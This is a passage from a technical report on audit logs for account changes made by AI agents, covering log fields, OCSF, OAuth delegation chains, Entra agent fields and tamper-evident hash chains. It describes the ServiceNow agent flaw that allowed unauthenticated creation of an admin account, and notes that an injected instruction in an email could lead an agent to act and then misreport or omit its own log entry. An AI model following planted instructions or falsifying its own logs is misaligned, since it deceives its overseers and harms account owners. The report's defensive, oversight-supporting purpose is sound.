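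Each entry should also record the exact reason for any failure. Repeated "account not found" errors suggest that someone is looking for valid usernames, while repeated address mismatches suggest that someone is testing the address comparison. The service can log the exact reason and still show the requester a general message, so that an attacker learns less.

Refusals by the model are harder to log. If the agent declines in conversation and never calls a tool, the tool has nothing to log. The chat software must write the entry instead, and it will sometimes fail to recognise that the user asked for an account change. Kuehlewind and Birkholz include refusals in their records of user-facing events, along with prompts and approvals.

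Sampling causes a similar loss. WorkOS accepts that engineers can monitor performance from 1% of requests but wants every agent action recorded. At the example service, a 1% sample would record about two of the day's 200 reset links sent to new addresses. If one of the 200 were a theft, there would be a 99% chance that the log had no entry for it.

### One takeover in two logs

A thin log might hold these two lines (invented) for the theft of Maria's account:

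`09:14:07  support-agent  replace-email    account 4471  success`

`09:14:48  support-agent  send-reset-link  account 4471  success`

The full entries for the same two events, also invented, could look like this. Shortened keyed hashes stand in for the email addresses.

| Field | Email replacement | Reset link |
|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | chg-80213 | chg-80219 |
| Took effect | 09:14:07.312 | 09:14:48.090 |
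| Recorded | 09:14:07.655 | 09:14:48.401 |
| Account affected | 4471 | 4471 |
| Actor | Support agent, for a requester who is not signed in | Support agent, for a requester who is not signed in |
| Attribute changed | Email address, replaced | None yet; password reset link issued |
| Old value | 3fa1… | None |
| New value | c920… | None; link addressed to c920… |
| Tool and build | replace_email, build 518 | send_reset_link, build 518 |
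| Code path | Recovery chat | Recovery chat |
| Model and configuration | Model of 30 August, configuration 212 | Model of 30 August, configuration 212 |
| Session | s-5590 | s-5590 |
| Network and device | Network in Maria's home city; device new to the account | Network in Maria's home city; device new to the account |
| Proof required | Code sent to a contact point on file | Control of an address on file |
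| Proof given | Code sent to c920…, correct on the first try | Requester named c920… |
| Account to which the proof relates | None | 4471 |
| Checked by | Code checker 2.4: passed. Address comparison: not run | Address comparison 1.9: passed |
| Contact point's history on the account | Never on it before | On it for 41 seconds |
| Policy | Contact change, version 9 | Password reset, version 14 |
| Verdict | Allow | Allow |
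| Human approver | None | None |
| Agent's stated reason | "User confirmed the new address with a code" | "User has access to the email on file" |
| Result | Address replaced | Link delivered |

The reset looks proper in nearly every field. The rule called for an address on file, the comparison found a match, and the agent's reason is true. Only the 41 seconds and the session identifier, which links the reset to the email replacement, show a problem. The entry for the replacement shows the fault clearly. The rule called for a code sent to a contact point on file, but the requester supplied one from elsewhere, and the comparison that would have caught the difference didn't run.

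| Investigator's question | Thin log | Full entries |
|---|---|---|
| Which change came first? | The replacement, if the clocks agree | The replacement, by 41 seconds |
| Where did the reset link go? | Unknown | To c920…, the address that had just arrived |
| What had the requester proved? | Unknown | Control of the new mailbox |
| Was the cause deception, faulty code or an honest mistake by the agent? | Unknown | Most likely faulty code |
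| Which other accounts need review? | All that the agent changed | Those with c920…, and those where the comparison didn't run |
| Was the requester Maria? | Unknown | Unknown |

The staff can't answer the last question from the entries alone, because Maria might have lost her old mailbox and bought a new laptop in the same week. Someone has to ask her, through the old address or the phone number. With the full entries, the staff have fewer owners to contact and a reason to distrust the address now on file.

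### The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

A company that designs its own log fields will find it hard to combine its log with those of other products. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* says AI deployments make this harder, because model gateways, agent runtimes, tool calls and policy engines generate data that often crosses product boundaries. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard that gives security events common names and structures.

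AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that the project released version 1.8.0 on 16 March 2026, and that member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, had backed OCSF for ratification as an international standard by June 2026. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a third-party rendering of the schema, comes from a later version labelled 1.9.0-dev.

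The closest match for an AI-initiated change is OCSF's Account Change event class. Tenzir's *Account Change* reproduces the class from OCSF version 1.3.0. Excluding optional add-ons, it has eight required fields: category, class, activity, type, severity, time, event metadata, and the user whose account changed. Several of these carry little information of their own. For instance, the type number is the class number times 100 plus the activity number, so a password reset (activity 4 in class 3001) has type 300104.

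OCSF version 1.3.0 has activities for changing and resetting a password, enabling and disabling a login factor, and attaching a permission policy, but none for replacing an email address. The company would have to log Maria's email replacement as activity 99, "Other", with a name it chooses. Two companies could choose different names, and a search for one name across their logs would miss the other. OCSF recommends the fields for the actor and the result but doesn't require them, so an entry with only the required fields could lack both, which even the thin log line includes.

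An OCSF log entry can record both the old and new values. Automox, a software company, uses the `user` field for the account before a change and `user_result` for the account afterwards, according to its *OCSF Schema Overview*. OCSF recommends `user_result` but does not require it.

The class's closest thing to ownership evidence is its list of authentication factors. lmodel's *AuthFactor* has fields for details such as the factor's type, the device, the provider and the email address or phone number. It has no field for the proof that the service required, the component that checked it or the address's history on the account. lmodel's *FactorTypeIdEnum* also defines the email factor as a code or link sent to the user's *registered* email address, which excludes a code sent to a stranger's new address. If a developer picks the email factor anyway, the standard-format entry will wrongly indicate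 that the code went to a registered address.

The AI additions in OCSF 1.8.0 don't fill these gaps. They are a *profile*, an optional set of fields that certain event classes can use. One part describes the model and the other describes the message. For the message, lmodel's *MessageContext* includes the prompt and token counts, and Tenzir's *Message Context* includes a role that can be user, assistant, tool, agent or orchestrator. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* attaches the profile to events for API calls, data stores and running processes, but doesn't list Account Change. A service would therefore write one event for the agent's tool call and another for the account change, and link them with a shared identifier. The OCSF object named "agent" is a monitoring program installed on a computer, not an AI agent.

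| What the entry needs | Nearest place in OCSF | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time and account | `time` and `user` | None |
| Attribute changed | Activity number | No value for a new email address in 1.3.0 |
| Old and new value | `user` and `user_result` | New value only recommended |
| Tool and code path | Optional API details | No dedicated field for the code path |
| Model | AI profile on the API event | Not on the Account Change event |
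| Agent's configuration | None | No field for the version of its instructions |
| Result | `status` | Only recommended |
| Proof given | Authentication factors | Email factor assumes a registered address |
| Proof required, checker and address history | None | All of it |
| Policy and verdict | Authorization results | Confirmed only in one vendor's version of the class |
| Human approver and stated reason | None | No dedicated fields |

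The vendor in the table's policy row is Query, a security data company. Its *Account Change*, which builds on OCSF, includes an authorization result that records the outcome and the policies behind it.

A service can still use OCSF for an account change and put evidence that has no standard field in `unmapped`, an object meant for such data. Field names and meanings in that object are specific to each source, so a detection product that reads standard OCSF will not recognise "address comparison: not run" as a warning until someone writes a rule for that service's field.

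## Recording who acted when an AI acts for someone else

Logging software usually takes the actor's name from the credential that came with the request. If an AI agent works with a person's credential, the entry shows that person. Suppose Ruth, an administrator at an invented company, lets an agent use her login, and the log then contains this line:

`11:02:16  ruth  assign-role  account 882  administrator  success`

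Ruth may have assigned the role herself or told the agent to do it. The agent may have acted on a sentence in an email it was reading for her, or a thief may have used her login. The log line would be the same in all four cases.

Many companies instead give their agents a shared *service account*, a login that belongs to a program. The log line then shows `svc-itdesk`, and if 300 employees can write to the agent, any of them could have started the change. An API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, causes the same problem because everyone who holds a copy leaves the same entry. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, reports that almost every provider it has scored recognises agents by a long-lived API key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using such keys for agents, partly because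 a key conveys no identity.

### Five roles to keep apart

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, want every agent to have its own identifier and every audit trail to record the user the agent acts for. That covers the agent and the user, but an account change can involve five parties. Suppose Omar, a team leader, asks his company's IT agent to make Lena a payroll system administrator. A contractor runs the agent, and Ruth, who is responsible for the company's payroll, approves the change.

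| Role | In the example | What goes wrong if the entry lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester: whoever asked for the change | Omar | Nobody knows whom to ask about the reason |
| Account owner: the person whose account changes | Lena | A change to one's own account looks like a change to someone else's |
| Agent: the AI system that made the change | The IT agent, with its own identifier | One faulty agent looks like all the others on the same login |
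| Operator: the organisation that runs the agent | The contractor | Investigators don't know who holds the agent trace |
| Approver: the person who allowed this change | Ruth | A change that nobody approved looks like an approved one |

The entry also needs the login or token whose permissions the agent used, because it may not belong to any of the five. In this example, it could be `svc-itdesk`.

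One person often has several roles. If Maria asks her own assistant to change her phone number, she is the requester, the owner and the approver. The log should repeat her identifier in all three fields, so that an empty field always means nobody filled that role. An empty approver field is normal for a routine change but alarming when the change adds an administrator.

### Delegation and impersonation

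OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a user give a program access to an account at another service without handing over the password. An *authorization server* issues the program a *token*, a piece of data, usually signed, that specifies whose access it carries, for which purpose and until when. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in January 2020, defines how a program can trade one token for another and distinguishes two ways for the program to act for a user.

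With *impersonation*, the agent receives a token that identifies only the user. The server can limit what the token allows and for how long, but within those limits the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. With *delegation*, the token identifies both the user and the agent.

| What the agent uses | Who appears in the log | What an investigator still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
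| The user's password or open session | The user | Whether an agent was involved |
| An impersonation token | The user | Whether an agent was involved, unless the authorization server logged the exchange |
| A shared service account | The service account | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| A delegation token | The user and the agent | Whether the user wanted this particular change |

Impersonation lets a service built before agents existed accept the token without new code. A company that needs impersonation to support such a service can make it easier to trace who acted by logging every exchange at the authorization server, with an identifier for the issued token. The account service logs the same identifier, so an investigator can match the two records.

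### How the chain travels with a request

Suppose Maria asks her assistant, `assistant-7`, to replace her phone number at every service she uses. The assistant passes the job to `updater-2`, an agent that another company runs for this purpose. With delegation, the chain could reach the account service in these steps:

1. Maria signs in and gives her permission. The assistant receives a token with Maria as its subject. The token can include a `may_act` entry, which identifies the assistant as a program allowed to act for her.
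2. The assistant sends this *subject token* to the authorization server, along with an *actor token* that proves its own identity. The server validates both and can check the assistant against the `may_act` entry.
3. The server issues a new token with Maria as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
4. The assistant sends the job and the new token to the updater. The updater sends that token to the server as a subject token, along with an actor token of its own.
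5. The server issues another token, in which the updater is the current actor and the assistant moves one level down.
6. The updater presents this last token to the account service, which checks it, changes the phone number and copies the chain into its log.

The contents of the last token might look like this (invented):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://accounts.example",
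  "exp": 1789466400,
  "scope": "phone.write",
  "sub": "user-4471",
  "act": {
    "sub": "updater-2",
    "act": {
      "sub": "assistant-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the service that may accept it. The expiry time, `exp`, counts seconds from the start of 1970 and here means 10:00 UTC on 15 September 2026. The `scope` allows only a new phone number. The subject, `sub`, is Maria. The outermost `act` is the current actor and the most deeply nested one is the earliest, so authority passed from Maria to `assistant-7` and then to `updater-2`. Because the token lists the two agents in reverse order, the log should store the chain chronologically.

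Jones and colleagues require the account service to base its access decision on the top-level entries and the current actor. They treat earlier actors as "informational only". A developer who logs only the data used in that decision will therefore omit `assistant-7`, which an investigator needs to trace a bad request to its source.

The chain can also disappear before it reaches the service. If an agent sends a subject token without an actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when the agent sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes the actor. Because a correct request doesn't guarantee a chain, developers should inspect the tokens the server issues.

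Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the one it was exchanged for, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. If Maria withdraws her permission at 9:30, the updater's token may keep working until 10:00. A log entry from 9:45 would show a valid token in her name, so an investigator would need a record of when she withdrew permission to notice the problem.

Token exchange also assumes that the user already has a token, and a locked-out user has none. A developer could make the server issue a token with Maria as its subject anyway, to let the support agent's request through. The log would then show that the change was made on Maria's authority before anyone had proved that she wanted it. Jones and colleagues mention a case that fits account recovery better, in which a program acts on its own behalf and neither delegation nor impersonation applies. The support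 agent is then the subject, Maria's account is the target, and the requester field holds "not signed in".

### Gaps in the chain

RFC 8693 works best when one authorization server issues every token, and it leaves much open once a request crosses company boundaries. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. The paper proposes six options, some of which disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. If companies adopt those options, a chain that lists one agent could mean that only one agent acted or that the server left out others, so the log would need a field for which option applied.

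McGuinness (2026) also warns in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that a server reissuing a token copies the earlier actors into it without authenticating each of them again, so `assistant-7` is in the updater's token because some earlier server put it there. The name may also be ambiguous because two operators can each have an `assistant-7`, so McGuinness requires a second entry for the organisation or system that assigned the name. A log should store both the name and this second entry.

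He also warns against using OAuth's client identifier as the agent's name, as many services do. That identifier belongs to a registered application, which can run many agents, so it comes closer to identifying the operator or the product. He proposes marking AI systems with an entry called `sub_profile`, which takes values such as `ai_agent`. When the entry is missing, the service must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply its stricter rules.

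In a companion proposal by McGuinness, every agent in the chain signs a statement about its own part, and a hash chain links the statements. This would make it much harder for one server to invent an earlier actor. All of these proposals are still drafts. Someone building a log today can rely on the chain only as far as they trust the servers that issued the tokens, and should record which server issued the last one.

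### From Maria's request to the changed number

A token shows that the updater was allowed to change Maria's phone number, but not that she asked for the change. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes records that connect a user's intent with the delegation, the authorization and the final action. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

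Under the proposal, the user's software, the agents and the services each write records of their own behaviour. All records from one request share a trace identifier, which is sent with the request, for example in the token or in a header of the web request. The table lists the four types of record, and its last column applies them to Maria's request.

| Record | What it captures | Maria's case (invented) |
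|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals | Maria asks for a new phone number at every service |
| Authorization transition | Permissions before and after an event | Her approval adds "change phone number" to "read contact details" |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The assistant lets the updater change phone numbers until 10:00 |
| Action | The operation, at the point where it took effect | The account service replaces the number on account 4471 |

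If the updater also replaced Maria's email address, an auditor could compare that action with the delegation record and find that it exceeded the permission. But if the assistant had passed on too broad a permission, such as the right to change all contact points, the permission would cover the change. The auditor would then need the interaction record, because only Maria's original message would show that she never asked for a new email address.

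According to the draft's text, the subject of every token issued for a request is a human user, but its sample token has the agent as the subject and lists the user in a separate field. Logging software that follows RFC 8693 would read that token as if the agent were acting for itself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz call the field names and encodings in their samples placeholders, so the sample token may change.

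They also use two versions of the chain, a nested one in the token and a flat list for headers and records. They leave the rules for reconciling the two to a later specification. Until those rules exist, a log should show which version it contains, because a sender can put any names in an unsigned header.

A company may also shorten the chain for privacy, because a complete list shows each outside service who took part earlier in the request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that the company could replace the list with a meaningless code before the request leaves its systems, and keep its own record of what the code stands for. Maria's account service would then have to ask the assistant's operator who was behind the request.

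The architecture is meant for proving afterwards what happened, and live detection is outside the draft's scope. It also doesn't solve cases where a service refuses to record events or where operators in every role collude.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz published the first version of their draft in May 2026 and the current version, 01, on 7 September 2026. It is an individual submission without the backing of an IETF working group, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless they update it. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is further along, since the IETF working group on software workload identity adopted it and replaced it with its own draft in September 2026. According to API Evangelist, the proposal requires audit records to include the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links related records. That list doesn't include the operator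 or the approver.

### Agent fields in Microsoft Entra

Some commercial logs already mark agents. Companies use Microsoft Entra ID, a directory service, to manage the accounts of employees and programs. An agent in Entra ID has up to three parts: a *blueprint*, which is the template for a kind of agent; an *agent identity*, which is one running agent; and a user account, which lets the agent act as a user. Microsoft logs each part under the event names it already used for applications, programs and people, and adds a field called `agentType`.

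| What happened | Event name in the audit log | `agentType` |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created a blueprint | Add application | `agenticApp` |
| Someone created an agent identity | Add service principal | `agenticAppInstance` |
| Someone created a user account for an agent | Add user | `agentIDuser` |

An "Add user" event may record a new employee's account or a new agent's account, and a reviewer has to check `agentType` to see which. The log has this field for the initiator, performer and target of a change, so a reviewer can distinguish an employee who creates an agent from an agent that creates an employee's account. A second field, `blueprintId`, links an agent to its blueprint, the template it was built from. If a blueprint is faulty, a reviewer can search for its identifier to find the changes made by every agent built from it.

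Someone who reads the log through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface, can miss the value `agentIDuser`, which marks an agent's user account. Graph returns this value only if the request includes a particular header.

Sign-ins are harder to follow because agents may sign in with their own permissions or with a user's, and their entries can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing monitoring rules, dashboards and alerts don't recognise the new `agentType` values. A rule that checks only interactive sign-ins, where a person enters credentials, will miss sign-ins by an agent's user account, which appear in the non-interactive log. The warning concerns sign-in logs, but an old audit rule that treats every "Add user" event as a new employee would also fail to recognise agents.

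Microsoft rates the work of updating these rules as low, but its two pages use different labels. The warning places agent identities under the type "agent ID user", while the Entra documentation uses almost the same words for an agent's user account and lists agent identities separately. It is safer to let a known agent sign in and base the filter on the resulting entry.

All these fields depend on someone having registered the agent as an agent. If an employee lets an unregistered agent use their ordinary login, the entry will have the value `notAgentic`, which correctly describes the employee's account but doesn't show who or what was using it.

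### The ServiceNow flaw and a false first name in the chain

The flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420, shows how a log could attribute actions to the wrong person even when the agent is registered and works as designed. GCVE's public database entry, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (12 January 2026), rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

According to AppOmni, the fault was in a connection that let outside software send messages to ServiceNow's agents. The connection checked a credential that identified the software but not the person using it. It then matched the person to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. The system processed the rest of the conversation under that account.

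The researcher who found the flaw tested it under an administrator's identity. The agent asked him to confirm before it created the new account and again before it assigned the administrator role, and he confirmed both times. A log that took its names from the conversation would therefore list the real administrator as both requester and approver. An investigator would have good reason to suspect that the administrator had created a secret account. The new account would act under its own name, and only the entry for its creation would lead back to the conversation.

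A delegation token would not have corrected this, because it would still have falsely named the administrator as the subject, with the agent as the actor. The entry needs a field for how the service identified the requester. If that field said "matched by email address, no second factor", an investigator could search for every account change that relied on such a match. The investigator would also trust the confirmations less, because they came through the same unverified conversation as the request.

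As of 14 January 2026, the GCVE entry listed no exploitation. That is somewhat less reassuring than for other flaws, because a company without such a field in its log could easily mistake an attack for its administrator's work.

### Agents that nobody declares

A delegation chain shows whose authority each system accepted. The sign-in, or the proof of ownership in account recovery, has to establish that the request came from the right person. If a thief signs in as Maria and asks her assistant to change the phone number on her account, every server issues a valid token, and the chain is the same as if Maria had asked.

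An undeclared agent in Maria's signed-in browser leaves no chain showing who acted for whom. The service receives her session, her network address and a device it has had on record for years, just as it would if she had typed the number herself. Very fast typing may suggest a program, but an agent can also work at a human pace, and some people fill in forms quickly with password managers and other tools.

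When a change is made through a user's session and no agent has identified itself, the log can record "session of user 4471, no agent declared", which is accurate whether or not an agent was involved. A service can reduce these entries by making it easy for agents to get their own tokens, because users then have less reason to share their sessions, but an attacker with a stolen session still has no reason to declare an agent.

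## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and lawful to hold

When a support agent replaces an email address, the request usually passes through three components, and any of them could write the log entry. The agent calls a tool. A *gateway*, which is software between the agent and its tools, passes the call on or blocks it. The account service then commits the change to the database.

### Who writes the entry

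| Writer | What it can see | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The conversation, its own tool calls and the replies | Anything the model fails to report, and whether the database really changed |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, with arguments and replies, and every call it blocks | Calls that take another route, and changes that finish after a timeout |
| Account service | Every change it commits, with the old and new values | The conversation, and requests that the agent or gateway refused |

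The account service should write the main entry in the same database *transaction* as the change, because changes normally can't take effect without the service. A transaction is a group of writes that either all take effect or all fail, so Maria's new address can't be saved without an entry. If the audit log is on another system, the service can first write the entry to a table in the accounts database, and a separate program can keep trying to copy it to the log until it succeeds. This arrangement still misses edits that an administrator or a repair script makes directly in the database.

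The gateway and the agent should keep records too, especially of attempts they reject. A gateway can only record the calls that pass through it. Microsoft warns of a similar gap in Entra. If a call to an agent doesn't go through Entra, nobody can tie the audit records to a specific user, and Entra has no direct view of what happens inside the software that hosts the agent.

### A model that logs its own actions

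Microsoft's *Entrabot* is a research prototype that gives an AI agent on someone's computer its own Entra account. The agent can send messages, share files and add people to chats. Microsoft's *MCP tools* lists 34 tools that the language model can call. One of them, `audit_log`, writes a log entry, and the model is supposed to call it before doing anything on the user's behalf.

The model writes the action and the affected item in the entry, so the entry records the model's own description of what it is about to do. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the model to add an outsider to a chat, it may log a different action or none at all. The tool also sets the outcome to "success" unless the model supplies another value, so an entry written on time, before the action, is marked successful by default even though the action hasn't happened yet.

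Entrabot uses ordinary code as well as the model to keep its log. Microsoft's *Audit* describes how this code writes "pending" before every file operation that goes through Microsoft Graph and "success" or "failure" afterwards, whatever the model does. Entra's sign-in logs can't provide the same record for other operations, because they don't show what the agent did after signing in.

The project promises that if an audit write fails, the action does not proceed. The logging function can't enforce this alone, because it raises an error and the code that called it has to stop the action. The promise also doesn't cover actions the model never tries to log.

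Entrabot keeps its log in a file on the user's computer, where a program running with that user's permissions could probably edit it. Microsoft (2026) contrasts this log, which covers a single process, with Agent 365, a commercial product that collects traces of tool calls from agents across a company. Agent 365 relies on developers to add its tracing software to each agent, so it too can miss some agents.

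### Testing for missing entries

A supplier's documentation doesn't prove that a log is complete. Datadog Security Labs found that some administrative changes to agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio produced no log event, although Microsoft had documented them as logged. Microsoft has also fixed a fault that let Copilot use a file without the audit record listing it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

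A service can test its own log by comparing it with the database:

1. List every change to an account record from the database's own change stream, the running list of writes that many databases keep for recovery and copying.
2. For each change, look for a log entry with the same change identifier, account, attribute and new value.
3. Divide the number of changes without a matching entry by the number of all changes. The result is the *unmatched share*.

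For one invented day at the example service, the result might look like this:

| Code path | Changes in the database | Without a log entry | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat for signed-in users | 90,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| Recovery chat | 9,800 | 6 | 0.06% |
| Fallback recovery path | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 100,000 | 75 | 0.075% |

The fallback path loses almost a third of its entries, even though the total looks harmless. Reporting the share lost on each code path matters because a missing check can go unnoticed on a rarely used path, as may have happened at Meta.

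Comparing nightly copies of the accounts is easier than reading the change stream, but it misses any change reversed before the next copy. A thief could replace Maria's address at nine, use the reset link and restore the old address by noon. Comparing only totals is also unsafe, because 75 duplicate entries would hide 75 missing ones.

The service should also check that each log entry matches an actual account change. An entry without a change may mean that the software logged a success before the database rejected the write. Sending a reset link may not change the account record, so those entries need a separate test, such as a comparison with the mail system's list of sent messages. The service can compare refused attempts with the gateway's records. It can also make planned changes to test accounts through every code path and check that each one appears in the log.

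*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) proposes minimum standards for audit logs that hospitals and clinics share. At least 98% of fields should be present and have the correct data type, at least 99% of records should be complete, and records should reach the monitoring system within 24 hours.

Hoang proposes these thresholds but does not test them. The checklist comes from a review of 15 studies, and the separate simulation, which ran detectors on artificial logs, did not vary how complete the logs were. The simulation is weak evidence even for the detectors, because Hoang reports in the abstract that simple rules caught every planted anomaly in the smaller dataset, but reports in the results section that they caught none.

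The proposed figures are also too loose for account recovery. If 99% completeness means that 1% of entries can be missing, the example service could lose 1,000 a day, five times the number of reset links it sends to new addresses. If each entry has 25 fields and 2% of all fields can be empty, half of the entries could lack the history of the contact point. A delay of 24 hours is far longer than the 41 seconds between the theft of Maria's address and the reset. For changes to contact points and login factors, the sensible target is zero unmatched changes, with each exception investigated.

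### Showing that someone edited the log

An employee who has helped a thief, or an attacker with administrator rights, may want to change an entry afterwards. A *hash chain* can expose the edit. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that earlier hash:

`hash(n) = H(content(n), hash(n-1))`

Here *H* is an ordinary hash function. With invented and shortened hashes, three entries from Maria's case might look like this:

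| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code sent to c920… | None | 7b1e… |
| 2 | Email address replaced with c920… | 7b1e… | e04c… |
| 3 | Reset link sent to c920… | e04c… | 19d8… |

Suppose someone changes the new address recorded in entry 2. The entry's hash is now 55a0…, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, e04c…. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

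Someone hiding the edit would also write 55a0… into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3 from 19d8… to a6f3… and makes the three entries consistent again. The edit can then be detected only by comparing the new hash with a saved copy of the old one, 19d8…, so the service has to send the newest hash regularly to a system that the log's administrators can't change. The saved copy also shows whether someone has deleted the last entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

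The less often the service sends the hash, the more entries an editor can rewrite unnoticed. The example service makes about 70 account changes a minute. If it sends the hash every minute, an editor could rewrite roughly the last 70 entries, compared with up to about 100,000 if it sends the hash once a day.

Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite because anyone altering it also needs the signing key. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes that the log's operator sign each statement, so that the agent can't forge its own record. But a company that runs both the agent and the log still holds the key. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) therefore proposes that an independent party hold the evidence. Both documents are early drafts for internet standards.

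Neither signatures nor a hash chain can show that an entry was false when the software wrote it. If a bug makes the software record "address comparison: passed" for a comparison that never ran, the false entry still gets a valid hash and signature. A hash chain also can't reveal a change that nobody logged. The service still needs to compare the log with the database, and investigators still need evidence from outside the log, such as the mail system's records.

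### Sharif's draft for agent audit trails

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) combines a hash chain with a standard format for logging AI agents. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, submitted the current version, 01, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 19 August 2026. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless he updates it.

The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The draft permits an agent to write its own records at the two lowest of its five trust levels. Above those, it recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, with its own signing key. Sharif argues that a separate recorder has no incentive to leave things out. That is doubtful if the same company runs both the agent and the recorder. An appendix to the draft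 recommends that a different party run the unchangeable copy of the log.

The most useful addition in version 01 is a field showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards can't prove that anyone checked the request first. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the decision before any change to outside data and expects a linked record of the outcome afterwards. If Maria's account had only the first record, an investigator would know that the service had allowed a change but not what the outcome was.

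When the format is used to log account changes, someone can delete a whole session without breaking any other session's chain, because each session has its own. Sharif recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system, but this helps only if the session ended properly and the hash reached that system before the deletion.

The draft's other weakness is that it replaces a tool's arguments with a single hash of all of them together. If a thief adds the same address to forty accounts, the different account numbers produce forty different hashes, so an investigator can't search for the address. The hash also has no secret key, so someone could guess the arguments and check each guess against it. A service could use Sharif's chain and still keep a separate keyed hash of each contact point.

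Sharif says hashing and signing take about two milliseconds per record, but doesn't describe the tests behind that figure. He estimates that a record with optional fields takes up to 2,000 bytes. Two such records for each of the example service's 100,000 daily changes would take up to 400 megabytes a day, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Codes, passwords and identity documents

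The conversation is riskier to keep than the log entry for the account change, because users type passwords and one-time codes into support chats, sometimes unprompted, and upload passports to prove who they are. A one-time code usually stops working within minutes, but a password may work for years and on other services.

| What the service keeps | What an investigator can do | What an investigator can't do | What a thief of the log gets |
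|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read a forged approval word for word and give the model the same text again | Prove who typed it | Every password and document in the chat |
| Redacted text | Follow the conversation and see that the user gave a code | Recover the removed details or fully repeat the session | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Keyed hashes of selected details | Find the same address or document number in other sessions | Read the conversation or find similar wording | Little, unless the key is stolen too |

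A service should redact text before writing it to the log, because a secret removed later may already be in backups. Redaction software finds card numbers and six-digit codes fairly easily, but it can miss a secret described in words, such as "my dog's name and then 1987". It can also remove an order number that an investigator needed. Replacing each email address with its keyed hash, instead of a blank, keeps the text readable and lets an investigator follow one address across sessions. The software should remove passwords and one-time codes entirely.

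A service can reasonably keep account entries with keyed hashes the longest, redacted conversations for less time, and full text only briefly, with few people able to read the full text. These periods have to allow for breaches that are discovered late. If Meta had deleted its full traces after 30 days, it would have lost those from the first two weeks of the Instagram breach by the time it discovered the problem on 31 May. A service that suspects a breach should suspend deletion of records from the affected sessions, since it will need them to find the victims.

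Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain, because removing a record breaks the link to the next one. Sharif's solution is a *tombstone*, a record that replaces the deleted one and stores its original hash and the reason for deletion. The links still match, but nobody can check what the deleted record contained, so a dishonest administrator could use a false deletion request to hide a theft. Creating a tombstone should therefore require a second person's approval. Alternatively, the service can encrypt the personal details with a separate key for each account and include only the encrypted version in the chain. When the details must be erased, the service deletes the key, and the chain stays intact.

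### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has three main provisions on logs, all for *high-risk* AI systems. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. A company that builds its own support agent can be both.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, when designing the system | Make the system able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
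| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Do the same with the logs under its own control |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed when the high-risk duties apply, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Sharif's draft came out three weeks after the amendment but still gives the old date of August 2026, so developers shouldn't rely on its legal sections for planning.

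An ordinary support agent may not be a high-risk system under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and resetting a password for a photo-sharing account is none of these. A selfie check may also fall outside the list, which excludes biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An agent that also decides whether a person qualifies for a public benefit would be on the list. A company whose agent isn't high-risk can still use Article 12 as a design guide, but it can't cite the six-month rule as its reason for keeping chats.

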